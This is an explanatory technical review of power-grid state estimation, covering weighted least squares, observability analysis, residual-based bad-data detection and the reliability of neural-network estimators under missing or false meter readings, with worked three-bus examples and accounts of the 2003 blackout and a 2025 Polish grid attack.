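# Reliability of learned state estimators in power grids under false data and lost measurements

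## What a state estimator does and how its data go wrong

Power system state estimation calculates the voltages throughout an electricity grid from meter readings that are noisy and usually incomplete. Control centres have relied on it for decades. The classical method fits the voltages to the readings using the grid's physical equations. More recently, researchers have built learned estimators, mostly neural networks, which are trained on past or simulated examples to compute the voltages directly from the readings. Readings are sometimes missing or false, and the two kinds of estimator behave differently when that happens.

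### The grid, its meters and the users of the estimate

Engineers treat a grid as a set of buses joined by lines and transformers. A bus is a node where lines, loads and generators meet, such as the busbar of a substation. The voltage at a bus oscillates, so engineers describe it with a magnitude and an angle, which measures how far the oscillation runs ahead of or behind the one at a chosen reference bus. The state of the grid is the list of these magnitudes and angles for every bus. Given the state and the electrical properties of the lines, a short calculation gives the power flow on every line, including lines without meters.

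Voltage magnitudes usually appear "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value. A reading of 1.02 per unit on a 161-kilovolt bus means about 164 kilovolts. Power has its own base, often 100 megawatts, which makes 0.10 per unit equal to 10 megawatts.

Most readings reach the control centre through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). According to *August 14th Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004), the official report on the 2003 North American blackout, remote terminal units in power plants and substations gather switch positions, voltages and power values, and a master station collects these at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are less common but faster. They report voltage and current many times a second, with time stamps precise enough to compare angles between distant places. *Machine Learning-Based State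 Estimation for an Actual Transmission System* (Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) studies an anonymised US grid where PMUs sit directly on about 133 of 1,493 buses, or 9%.

Operators need a state estimate because the raw readings contradict one another slightly and leave gaps. The estimate removes the contradictions, fills the gaps and feeds other programs. Alarm programs compare estimated voltages and flows with their limits. Contingency analysis starts from the estimated state, simulates the loss of a line or a generator, and lists the overloads that would follow. Voltage control uses the estimate to decide where to raise or lower the voltage, and in markets that price power by location, the estimated flows affect the prices. Errors in the estimate therefore affect these programs and prices. Yildiz, Abur and colleagues, in *Graph Neural Network-Assisted Methods for Resolving State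 Estimator Divergence*, name bad dispatch decisions, losses in the energy market and a higher risk of outages among the consequences.

### Fitting a state to the readings

The classical method begins with a measurement model:

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, h is the set of physical equations that give what each meter would read in state x if it were perfect, and e is the meters' error. Weighted least squares (WLS) chooses the x that minimises

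J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's normal error. The difference between a reading and the value that the estimated state implies for it is the residual. Dividing by the variance makes precise meters count for more: halve a meter's σ and its squared residual weighs four times as much. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero with known variances, the result is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, as Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction*, note. That condition matters later, because a stuck meter does not produce errors of this kind and WLS still gives it the weight of a healthy one.

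In a real grid h is nonlinear, so the program finds the state iteratively. It starts from a guess, linearizes h around that guess using the matrix H of its partial derivatives, solves the linear problem, and repeats from the improved guess. Each round requires solving equations with the gain matrix G = HᵀR⁻¹H, where R holds the variances of the meters' errors. The method works only if the readings determine the whole state, a property called observability.

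A grid of three buses is enough to see the method at work. Each pair of buses shares a line, and each line has a susceptance of 1, which sets how much power it carries for a given difference in angle. Bus 1 is the reference, with its angle fixed at 0. The example uses the linear or "DC" approximation, which takes all voltage magnitudes as 1 per unit, ignores losses and assumes small angle differences. The flow from bus i to bus j is then simply θᵢ − θⱼ, in per unit when the angles are in radians. That leaves two unknowns, θ₂ and θ₃, and four meters:

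| Meter | Value implied by the state | Row of H | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| P12, flow from bus 1 to bus 2 | −θ₂ | (−1, 0) | 0.10 |
| P13, flow from bus 1 to bus 3 | −θ₃ | (0, −1) | 0.20 |
| P23, flow from bus 2 to bus 3 | θ₂ − θ₃ | (1, −1) | 0.10 |
| Injection at bus 2 | 2θ₂ − θ₃ | (2, −1) | 0.00 |

The injection at a bus is the power that enters the grid there minus the power that leaves it. Bus 1 supplies 0.30, bus 3 consumes it, and a third of it passes through bus 2 on the way. Each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the value that *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability* (2026) uses for power readings in its simulations.

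With equal variances the weights cancel, and the minimum of J satisfies HᵀHθ = Hᵀz. Written out, that is

6θ₂ − 3θ₃ = 0

−3θ₂ + 3θ₃ = −0.30

and the solution is θ₂ = −0.10 and θ₃ = −0.20. The readings here are round numbers that fit together exactly, so all four residuals are zero. With ordinary meter noise they would not be, and the estimated angles would scatter around the true ones with standard deviations of about 0.006 at bus 2 and 0.008 at bus 3.

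### Four ways the data fail

Sometimes a meter's reading doesn't arrive. If the P13 reading is missing, the other three still give −0.10 and −0.20, but the result is less precise, with the standard deviation of θ₃ rising from 0.008 to 0.014. If enough other readings are also missing, those that remain no longer determine the state.

A lost reading does more harm when another value takes its place. If the communication system fills the gap with a zero, and the estimator treats it as a measurement, WLS returns −0.033 and −0.067, a third of the correct angles. The same meter failed in both cases, so the zero caused all of the error. An old value is harder to notice than a zero because it was correct when the meter took it. Yildiz and colleagues tested frozen readings on a standard 300-bus test grid. When loads had changed by 1% since the readings froze, the minimum of J was 276, compared with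 13 when the estimator ran only on the part of the grid with live readings. After a 10% change, the estimator found no solution. Such values also occur in field data. Moshtagh and colleagues had to remove missing, stale and zero entries from their PMU records before they could use them.

A meter can also be wrong by far more than its normal noise because it has stuck or someone set its scale incorrectly. Arithmetically, this is the same as the false zero, which is an error of twenty standard deviations on P13. But the control centre may learn from a communication log that a value is missing or old, whereas a wrong reading from a working link arrives on time and looks like any other. The remaining evidence against it is its disagreement with the other readings, which classical estimators test through the residuals.

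That evidence disappears when someone falsifies several readings together so that they remain consistent with the physics of the grid. The false readings then describe a state that the grid could be in but is not. *Graph Machine Learning* (Sadric, Pütz and colleagues, 2026), a review of nearly 800 papers on graph-based learning for power systems, notes that detectors based on residuals can fail against such coordinated false data.

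### Two documented events

The state estimator failure of 14 August 2003 fits none of these descriptions, because the error was in the model of the grid, not in the readings. The estimator belonged to MISO, the reliability coordinator for the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. The Task Force reconstructed what the estimator did that afternoon almost minute by minute.

At about 12:15 MISO's estimator returned a solution whose mismatch exceeded the accepted limit, because its model showed a 230-kilovolt line in service when the line was out. An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00. While tracing the fault, the analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and then forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. When restarted, the estimator failed again, because a 345-kilovolt line in a neighbouring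 coordinator's area had tripped at 14:02 and MISO's model did not receive that line's status automatically. An operator mistakenly believed the line was in service, and an engineer spent about twenty minutes trying to reach a solution on that assumption before a telephone call corrected the mistake. Contingency analysis ran at 15:41, and automatic operation returned by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

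This case shows that a wrong line status can stop a classical estimator even when the meter data are correct, and that its users can be left without an estimate for hours. The estimator did not cause the blackout by itself. The Task Force lists the coordinator's inadequate diagnostic support as one cause among several. FirstEnergy had also lost its own alarm software shortly after 14:14, although its control system generally continued to collect valid measurements. At the time, MISO regarded its estimator as still under development.

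The Polish attack of 29 December 2025 stopped readings from reaching grid operators. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, attackers damaged equipment at the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the distribution grid. This equipment included the remote terminal units, so the distribution operators could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely. The attack affected at least 30 farms, but they kept generating, and the transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the Polish system. CERT Polska says that even losing all their output would not have threatened the system's stability in that period.

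The event shows that a common cause can stop many sites from sending data on the same day. Studies that delete individual readings at random do not reproduce that pattern. The event does not show how any state estimator performed with the missing data. It is also not a case of false data injection, since CERT Polska describes all the attacks as purely destructive. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack in the same month that briefly stopped a steam turbine at a smaller heat and power plant. A stopped turbine is a real change in the grid, and correct readings would reflect it.

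### Why researchers propose learned estimators

One argument for learned estimators is speed. A PMU that sends 30 readings a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each estimate, and a method that repeats its corrections until they settle has no fixed running time. The neural network of Moshtagh and colleagues estimated all 1,493 buses in 0.15 to 0.2 milliseconds. But not every learned estimator is fast. Jolotia and Pareek use a large pretrained model that looks up past examples during estimation. It took 239 to 393 seconds to make 100 estimates on a 118-bus grid, compared with 81 seconds for WLS.

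Sparse metering is a stronger reason to use a learned estimator. Transmission grids, which carry power over long distances, have many meters. Distribution grids, which deliver it to homes and businesses mostly along branching lines, have few, and the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars has made their state harder to guess. E.DSO (2025), the association of European distribution operators, counts state estimation among the tools needed for active management of low-voltage networks. WLS has no unique answer there unless someone supplies pseudo-measurements, which are forecasts or historical values used in place of readings. A learned estimator instead approximates the average state across all the situations in which the available readings would occur, and that average exists however few the readings are. Where readings are scarce, though, its estimate relies more on the training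 examples.

The third reason is that operators often lack a good model of their own distribution grid. Sadric and colleagues report that even the basic connections are often not reliably known. However, the training data tend to come from such a model, which weakens this argument. Moshtagh's team produced its 25,000 training cases by running a power-flow program, which solves for the voltages given the loads, on the utility's grid model in a single configuration. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) describes assuming known connections and line parameters during training as standard practice. A neural network trained this way doesn't use the grid model when it runs, but it has learned from data that contain the model's errors.

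### Use by grid operators in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public account of a transmission operator running its control room on a learned estimator. Moshtagh and colleagues come closest at the transmission level, with what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of such an estimator on field PMU data. They scored it on about 300 recorded samples from five minutes of one August afternoon and did not connect it to live operations.

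The strongest claim about distribution grids concerns the utility AEP Texas. Distributech's *From Grid Visibility to Predictive Intelligence* (2026), an abstract for an industry conference, announces a full-scale deployment there, covering more than 1.1 million end customers, that infers how the grid is connected and estimates voltage, load and energy flow at equipment without sensors. The abstract is promotional, claims that accuracy exceeds operational thresholds without giving a figure, and does not specify the estimation method. It is therefore evidence of use but little evidence of reliability.

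The other public examples are trials or something else altogether:

- Eurelectric's *Siemens* (2026), a case note from the European electricity industry association, presents a neural estimator that needs one live measurement per secondary substation. Its results come from a proof of concept on real grid test data.
- Marten, Dipp and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based State Estimation with Focus on Distribution Grids with few Measurements*, were testing neural estimators on two realistic low-voltage grids with artificial load data.
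- FFG, the Austrian research funding agency, supports a project that follows a small trial with the municipal utility of Kapfenberg. Its target is a prototype at technology readiness level 7, meaning one demonstrated in its operating environment, that recognises at least 90% of critical grid states with under 10% false alarms.
- UK Power Networks, a British distribution operator, built a machine-learning model of its low-voltage network, but that model predicts load for planners and does not estimate voltages for operators.

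Utilities use AI for other tasks, including setting maintenance priorities and forecasting demand (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). An expert cited in the article doubts that most utilities could later trace which inputs an AI system had used and how it reached its output.

### How studies measure error

Nearly all the evidence on learned estimators therefore comes from experiments, which report errors as averages. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared errors, so large errors dominate it. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, so it has the same unit as the errors. For the three-bus grid with a false zero at P13, the two angles are off by 0.067 and 0.133 radians. The MAE is 0.100, the MSE 0.011 and the RMSE 0.105.

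An MSE can look small just because squaring a small number makes it smaller. The frozen readings in the 300-bus test gave an MSE of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ for voltage magnitude after the 1% load change. Its square root is 0.0073 per unit, about seven times the noise that simulations commonly assume for a voltage meter. Averages also hide local failures. On a grid of 1,493 buses, an angle error of 5 degrees at a single bus adds only about 0.003 degrees to the MAE. The Siemens case note is unusual in also giving the largest error, which was roughly 1.5%, with an RMSE below 0.2%.

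Studies also differ in the reference they use to measure error. Jolotia and Pareek use the true state, which is available in a simulation, although the past examples their model uses contain WLS estimates. Yildiz and colleagues instead run a classical estimator on the full set of simulated readings and treat its solution as the ground truth. The two references are close when readings are clean and plentiful, but they can differ greatly when some readings are false. In the three-bus grid with the false zero, a learned estimator that returned −0.033 and −0.067 would have an MAE of 0.100 against the true state and of zero against the WLS solution from the same readings.

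Field data do not include the grid's true state. Moshtagh and colleagues compared their estimates at buses with PMUs to the same readings they had fed into the network, a comparison that cannot reveal a faulty meter or an error at the 1,360 buses without PMUs. For the whole grid, they used a SCADA snapshot from 2:30 p.m. as the reference. The better of their two networks had a mean angle error of 0.041 degrees on simulated cases withheld from training and 0.851 degrees on the field data. The field error fell to 0.177 degrees when they trained on loads varied by only 5% around that snapshot, but a network trained so close to the reference would produce estimates close to it even if it made little use of the PMU readings.

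## How classical estimators find out that measurements are insufficient

WLS can estimate only what the readings determine, so control-centre software checks whether the available measurements are sufficient before it solves. *JuliaGrid* (Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source package for grid calculations, describes the usual order. A topology processor first uses switch positions to establish which buses are connected. Observability analysis then determines whether the readings fix a single state and, if they don't, which pseudo-measurements would supply the missing information. The software then computes the WLS solution and tests for bad data. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (Giannakis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2013) adds that the observability check has to run during live operation, because instruments fail, data arrive late and switching changes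 the grid.

### Enough readings in the wrong places

A grid can have the required minimum number of measurements and still leave some buses undetermined, so the obvious check, counting the readings, is not sufficient. pandapower's *State Estimation*, a manual page for another open-source package, gives such a minimum as the requirement.

Suppose that only two meters remain on the three-bus grid, one at each end of line 1–2. P12 reads 0.10, and P21, which counts flow in the opposite direction, reads −0.10. That makes two readings for two unknown angles. Their rows in H are

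(−1, 0)

(1, 0)

The second row is the first with its sign reversed, so the second meter duplicates the first and adds nothing about bus 3. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it has. A grid is observable when the rank of H equals the number of unknowns. Here the rank is 1 and there are 2 unknowns, so the grid is not observable. The two readings give θ₂ = −0.10, but every value of θ₃ fits them equally well.

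Larger grids have the same problem. When Jolotia and Pareek removed half the meters from a 118-bus test grid, they still had 362 readings for 235 unknowns, but H did not have full rank and WLS returned no estimate.

The analysis normally uses the DC approximation even if the estimator is nonlinear. Active power, which does useful work, depends mainly on the angles, while reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment, depends mainly on the voltage magnitudes. Power meters usually report both, so a program can test only whether the measurements determine the angles and apply the result to the magnitudes. According to Giannakis and colleagues, this also requires at least one voltage magnitude reading in each part of the grid that the program treats separately. Because H depends on which lines are in service, a wrong line status, like the one in MISO's model in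 2003, can make the analysis wrong.

### The numerical method

Alcir Monticelli and Felix Wu set out the standard numerical method in a pair of papers in 1985. It uses the gain matrix G, which a WLS program has to factorise anyway. Factorising G eliminates the unknowns one at a time, and each elimination divides by a number called the pivot. If a pivot is zero, the readings do not determine all the unknowns.

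For the two meters on line 1–2, G has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), apart from a common factor for the meters' variance, so its pivots are 2 and 0. If the remaining meters are P13 and P23 instead, the rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), both pivots are 1, and the grid is observable.

A zero pivot shows that something is missing but not where. To find out, the program looks for observable islands, parts of the grid in which the readings determine the flow on every line. It sets all readings to zero and checks whether power could still flow somewhere. In an observable grid it couldn't, because any flow would show up on at least one meter. With the two meters on line 1–2, the steps are:

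1. Assign an arbitrary angle, say θ₃ = 1, where the zero pivot occurred. Solving for the other angle gives θ₂ = 0.
2. Calculate the flows. Line 1–2 carries nothing, which agrees with its two meters, but lines 1–3 and 2–3 each carry a flow of size 1 that no meter registers.
3. Remove those two lines, discard any injection meter whose equation included them, and repeat the test on what remains.

Buses 1 and 2 form one island and bus 3 forms another. Gou and Abur (2000) showed in *A direct numerical method for observability analysis* how to use the triangular factors of the singular gain matrix to find the islands without repeating the test.

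Utilities adopted the numerical approach early. Wu, Liu and colleagues (1988), in *Observability analysis and bad date processing of state estimation*, built a version into the Norwegian State Power Board's estimator and tested it on a 99-bus model of southern Norway's main grid. Nucera and Gilles (1991), in *Observability analysis*, mentioned a numerical algorithm already running in several control centres.

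Computers round their results, so a pivot that should be exactly zero may come out as a tiny number, and the program needs a threshold below which it treats a number as zero. *Observability Analysis for Large-Scale Power Systems Using Factor Graphs* (Cosovic, Delalic and colleagues, 2019) calls sensitivity to this threshold the major drawback of numerical methods. If the threshold is too low, the program classifies an undetermined bus as determined, and if it is too high, the program requires pseudo-measurements that the grid doesn't need.

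### The topological method

The topological method avoids this arithmetic. The algorithm in *Power System Observability* (Krumpholz, Clements and Davis, 1980) is based on the layout of the network and handles both line flow and bus injection measurements. Giannakis and colleagues explain that the program tries to build a spanning tree, a set of lines that connects all the buses without forming a loop, in which each line has its own measurement. A flow meter can be assigned only to the line it measures, while an injection meter can be assigned to any one line at its bus. The grid is observable if the program can complete the tree.

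The two meters on line 1–2 can support only that line, so the tree doesn't reach bus 3. P13 and P23 support two different lines and complete the tree. P12 and the injection meter at bus 2 also complete it if the program assigns the injection to line 2–3.

Injection meters make the search harder because the program has to assign a line to each one, and a poor early assignment can block a later one. JuliaGrid's *Observability Analysis* gives an example that shows why the program may have to process several injections together. The grid has five buses and lines 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, with a flow meter on line 1–2 and injection meters at buses 2 and 3. The flow meter joins buses 1 and 2, which leaves four islands. Neither injection meter can join two islands by itself, since both equations involve the same three islands. Together, the two equations determine the two unknown angle differences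 among those three islands, so the program merges them and leaves bus 5 as a separate island.

The two methods usually agree. A spanning tree doesn't guarantee full rank for every possible set of line properties, but Giannakis and colleagues say it does for practical measurement matrices. But the topological method depends only on the positions of the meters, so it can't detect when G is close to singular.

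### Filling the gaps

Once the program has identified the islands, it can look for pseudo-measurements to connect them. Connecting k islands requires k − 1 additional independent equations, so the five-bus example needs one. JuliaGrid tests two candidates, an injection at bus 1 and a flow on line 4–5. The injection adds nothing, because bus 1 lies inside an island that is already determined. The flow connects bus 5 and makes the whole grid observable.

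Programs add as few pseudo-measurements as possible so that forecasts don't alter the parts of the state that real readings already determine. In the three-bus grid with its two meters on line 1–2, a forecast that bus 3 will consume 0.30 adds the equation 2θ₃ − θ₂ = −0.30. The meters give θ₂ = −0.10, so θ₃ = −0.20, which is correct. If the forecast is 0.24 instead, θ₃ becomes −0.17 and θ₂ stays at −0.10, so the error is confined to bus 3, which lacked a meter.

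Practitioners usually give a pseudo-measurement a large variance, so that WLS gives it less weight than a meter reading. In this example the variance does not affect the estimate, because no other reading involves θ₃ and WLS can adjust θ₃ to match the forecast exactly. *Numerical observability analysis based on network graph theory* (Korres, Katsikas and colleagues, 2003) calls a grid made observable with a minimal set of pseudo-measurements "barely observable".

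On distribution grids, pseudo-measurements may supply much of the input. De la Varga, Morales and Pineda (2025), in *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems*, object that conventional methods put them into WLS as if they were exact predictions, although they are statistical estimates from a limited number of past cases and their weights are also uncertain. The paper's method finds the past moments whose live readings most resemble the current ones, and uses the smart-meter data from those moments as a set of plausible values. The more those values vary, the less weight they receive. A more cautious version also allows for the chosen moments being unrepresentative. Compared with the basic version, it modestly reduced the largest errors, by up to 11% on two radial test grids and up to 18% on a meshed one. The method still assumes that the connections and line parameters are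 known.

### What the operator learns

The analysis separates buses whose state follows from live readings from those that rest on pseudo-measurements. It can also identify critical measurements, the ones whose loss would make the grid unobservable. VeraGrid, an open-source grid simulator, does this by removing measurements from the matrix one at a time and testing the rank again. For the three-bus grid, the results are as follows:

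| Available measurements | Rank of H | Observable islands | Critical measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| P12, P13, P23, injection at bus 2 | 2 | {1, 2, 3} | None |
| P13, P23 | 2 | {1, 2, 3} | Both |
| P12, P21 | 1 | {1, 2} and {3} | Grid already unobservable |
| P12, P21, forecast for bus 3 | 2 | {1, 2, 3} | The forecast |
| P23 | 1 | {1} and {2, 3} | Grid already unobservable |

With only P13 and P23, WLS returns the correct angles, θ₂ = −0.10 and θ₃ = −0.20. But both readings are needed to determine the angles, and neither can be checked against another. If a false zero replaces the P13 reading, WLS returns θ₂ = 0.10 and θ₃ = 0, and both residuals are zero. This happens because both measurements are critical. Giannakis and colleagues show that the residual of a critical measurement is always zero, whatever the reading, so the estimator has to accept it unchecked.

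A list of critical measurements covers the loss of one measurement at a time, but a communication failure can remove several at once. With all four meters working, the three-bus grid has no critical measurements and stays observable if any two are lost. A failure of the link to bus 1 removes both P12 and P13. The grid is still observable, but both remaining meters become critical, so the operator needs to repeat the analysis after each loss.

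VeraGrid lists the buses whose angles the readings don't fix relative to the reference bus. If only P23 remains, it correctly lists buses 2 and 3. Reporting the islands makes clear that the flow between these two buses is still known, which an operator might not realise from the list alone.

### Observable grids with poor estimates

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Gradient-Based Multi-Area Distribution System State Estimation* (2019) uses a graded alternative for distribution grids, the rank of H divided by the number of unknowns. This ratio shows how large the shortage is, but not which buses it affects. The three-bus grid scores 50% with P12 and P21, and also with P23 alone, although the first pair determines the angle at bus 2 and P23 alone determines no angle.

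A score of 100% doesn't mean the estimate is accurate. Suppose the forecast for bus 3 has a standard deviation of 0.06, a fifth of the load. With that forecast and the two meters on line 1–2, the grid passes the rank test, but the standard deviation of θ₃ is 0.030, nearly four times what it was with the original four meters. Giannakis and colleagues suggest that accuracy is probably a better criterion than observability for deciding where to install PMUs.

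If G is nearly singular, small input or rounding errors can cause large errors in the solution. The condition number measures how much these errors can be amplified. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so a condition number of 10¹³ could leave only about three of them reliable. One cause of a high condition number is a mixture of very precise and very imprecise measurements. For such cases, Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues offer an orthogonal method that factorises the weighted H without forming G, which avoids squaring the condition number.

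In Jolotia and Pareek's meter-loss tests, the condition number stayed below 10¹³ wherever H had full rank and exceeded 10³² wherever it didn't, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. Yet WLS returned an answer in some of the rank-deficient cases, with an error far above that of using each bus's historical average. Neither the number of measurements nor the bad-data checks indicated the problem.

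The three-bus grid shows how such an answer can look normal. With only P12 and P21, a solver that sets undetermined angles to zero returns θ₂ = −0.10 and θ₃ = 0, and both residuals are zero. In this solution, bus 3 supplies 0.10 to the grid, when it actually consumes 0.30. An observability check would have caught the problem, but not every program runs one. Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues reported in 2025 that pandapower had no such check, and *State estimation*, a manual page for the simulator VeraGrid, lists it as an option.

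Finally, WLS can fail on a grid that passes the rank test, because the test concerns a linear approximation and the full estimator's iterations may not converge. On a 70-bus distribution feeder where H had full rank, Jolotia and Pareek found that WLS converged in only 501 of 1,080 cases. They attribute the failures to numerical difficulty, since the measurements were sufficient. A failure to solve also stops the programs that depend on the estimate. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015), from the North American reliability regulator, describes an estimator that failed to solve for 37 minutes, which made real-time contingency analysis unavailable. Operators could still see the SCADA readings and control the grid.

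## How classical estimators detect false readings, and what they cannot see

Observability analysis depends on the meters' locations but not their readings, so it can't reveal a wrong reading. Classical estimators test for wrong readings after the WLS solution by checking whether the residuals are larger than normal meter noise would produce.

### The chi-square test

The first check uses the minimum value of J, the weighted sum of squared residuals, which WLS has already calculated. If the readings contain only normally distributed noise, this value follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns. This is the distribution of a sum of m − n squared independent standard normal variables, and its mean is m − n. Gross errors usually push J higher. The operator chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, say 1%, and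 the test reports bad data when J exceeds the value that noise alone would exceed 1% of the time.

Suppose P12 on the three-bus grid reads 0.20 instead of 0.10, an error of ten standard deviations, while the other three meters are correct. WLS returns θ₂ = −0.133 and θ₃ = −0.233, so both angles are off by 0.033. Four readings and two unknowns leave two degrees of freedom, for which the 99% threshold for J is 9.21. J is 66.7, so the test detects the problem. But J is a single number for the whole grid and does not indicate which meter is wrong.

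### Finding the wrong reading

The largest residual might seem to answer that, but WLS spreads each error over several residuals. The residual sensitivity matrix S describes how:

r = Se, where S = I − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹

Here r is the list of residuals, e the list of meter errors and I the identity matrix. The true state does not appear in the equation because WLS fits it completely, so only errors leave residuals. For the three-bus grid, S is:

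| Residual at | Error at P12 | Error at P13 | Error at P23 | Error at injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| P13 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| P23 | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Injection at bus 2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The diagonal gives the share of a meter's error that remains in its own residual, which is two thirds for P12 but only one third for P13. An error of 0.10 in P13 would leave residuals of the same size, 0.033, at P12, P13 and P23, so their raw sizes would not identify the faulty meter.

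The remedy is to divide each residual by its own standard deviation under normal noise, σᵢ√Sᵢᵢ. The result is the normalised residual. For the P13 error, the normalised residuals are 4.08, 5.77, 4.08 and 0, and the largest belongs to P13. For the P12 error in the main example, they are as follows:

| Meter | Reading | Value implied by the estimate | Residual | Normalised residual (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
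| P12 | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 8.16 |
| P13 | 0.20 | 0.233 | −0.033 | 5.77 |
| P23 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Injection at bus 2 | 0.00 | −0.033 | 0.033 | 5.77 |

The largest-normalised-residual test compares the largest of these values with a threshold. If the value is higher, the program removes that reading, solves again and repeats the test until no value exceeds the threshold. Here it removes P12. The other three readings then give −0.10 and −0.20, and their residuals are zero. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes an alternative that keeps the reading and subtracts its estimated error. That error is the residual divided by Sᵢᵢ, here 0.067 ÷ (2/3) = 0.10, and subtracting it restores the correct value.

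*PSSE Redux* (2017), a review of estimation methods, shows why the test works for one bad reading. In a linear model, removing a reading lowers J by the square of its normalised residual, so removing the reading with the largest normalised residual leaves the best fit. The proof does not extend to several bad readings, and removing them one at a time is only a rule of thumb.

The largest-normalised-residual test is also more sensitive than the chi-square test on large grids. With 1,000 more readings than unknowns, J averages 1,000 under normal noise and the 99% threshold is about 1,107. A single bad reading would need a normalised residual of about 10 to raise J from its average to that threshold. *Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation* (Kekatos and Giannakis, 2012) uses a threshold of 3.0 for the normalised residual. A healthy reading's residual exceeds 3.0 about 0.3% of the time,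 so adding meters produces more false alarms. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010) instead calculates the threshold from the false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

### Detecting an error without locating it

If the three-bus grid has no injection meter, the P12 error still raises J to 33.3, above the 99% threshold of 6.63 for one degree of freedom. But all three normalised residuals are now 5.77. The three remaining readings have to satisfy only one equation, P12 + P23 = P13, and they miss it by 0.10. Changing any one of them by 0.10 would make the equation hold, so the readings contain no evidence about which meter is wrong.

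*PSSE Redux* expresses this difference with a number D, the smallest number of noise-free readings in which two different states can differ. The estimator can detect any set of up to D − 1 bad readings, because the readings then match no possible state. It is guaranteed to locate them only if there are at most (D − 1)/2, rounded down. With three flow meters, D is 2, so the estimator can detect one bad reading but can't locate it. Adding the injection meter raises D to 3, so the estimator can locate any single bad reading.

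D is 1 if the grid has a critical measurement, whose residual is always zero. Its normalised residual is then zero divided by zero, so programs have to leave it out of the test.

### Leverage points

A leverage point is a measurement that is nearly critical. Its row in H, after weighting, lies far from the other rows, so it has an unusually strong pull on the estimate. Flow meters on very short lines are typical examples, because a short line has a high susceptance, so a tiny change in angle changes its flow a lot.

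If line 1–2 has a susceptance of 10 instead of 1 and only the three flow meters are kept, the diagonal entry of S for P12 falls to 0.005. If P12 is then wrong by 0.10, or ten standard deviations, the estimated flow on line 1–2 absorbs 99.5% of the error. All three normalised residuals are 0.7 and J is 0.5, so both tests miss the error. The angle at bus 2 is wrong by only 0.01 radians, but with a susceptance of 10 this is a flow error of about 0.10.

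No other test on these three meters could do much better. Without P12, the other two meters determine the angle at bus 2 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The resulting standard deviation for the flow on line 1–2 is 0.14, which is larger than the 0.10 error. Another meter near the short line would help more than a better test.

Aghamolki, Miao and Fan (2018), in *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification*, tested a similar case on a three-bus grid with one short line. They added a gross error first to the injection measurement at one end of the line, and then to the measurement of flow along it. In both cases the largest normalised residual, above 7, was at a working voltage meter on the third bus. The test would therefore have removed a correct reading and kept the false one.

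Operators can't always avoid leverage points. *Adaptation and Installation of a Robust State Estimation Package* (Chapman, 1999) describes work on the network of the utility EEF in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where lines shorter than 500 metres generally had one flow meter each. Keeping such a line in the model made its meter an extreme leverage point. If the line was left out, the operator had only the meter's reading for its flow and no way to check it.

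### Several errors at once

Errors in two meters interact if each affects the other meter's residual, which happens when the corresponding off-diagonal entry of S is large. On the four-meter grid, errors in P12 and P13 interact, but errors in P12 and P23 do not, because their entry is zero.

Suppose someone enters a wrong scale factor for the substation at bus 1, so that both of its flow meters read 50% too high. P12 then reports 0.15 and P13 reports 0.30, while the other two meters are correct. J is 16.7, so the chi-square test detects bad data. But the normalised residuals are 0 for P12, 2.89 for P13, 4.08 for P23 and 2.89 for the injection, so the program removes P23, which is correct. The remaining three readings fit exactly, leaving no residuals, but they give angles of −0.15 and −0.30, both 50% too large.

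Aghamolki and colleagues call interacting errors that agree in this way "conforming". On their three-bus system with two bad readings, the largest-normalised-residual test found the errors when they contradicted each other but missed both when they agreed.

Researchers have developed better search procedures. Chapman describes programs that remove a whole group of suspect readings and then restore them one by one until bad data reappear. Hypothesis testing identification, from the 1980s, uses the part of S that belongs to the suspects to estimate all their errors together, and then tests each error separately. Mili, Van Cutsem and Ribbens-Pavella found this method generally better than removing one reading at a time, although it could still miss errors that masked one another. In the example of the wrong scale factor, P12 has a normalised residual of zero, so it would not become a suspect.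 If the suspects are P23 and P13, the method attributes the entire error to P23.

When many readings are bad, the first WLS solution may be too inaccurate for residual tests to work from. *Boundary Defense against Cyber Threat for Power System Operation* (2019) tested nonlinear least squares on a large grid and stopped at 2% bad data, about 380 readings, because the estimate had deteriorated so much. The paper concludes that residual tests are ineffective there because they depend on an estimate that the bad data have already distorted.

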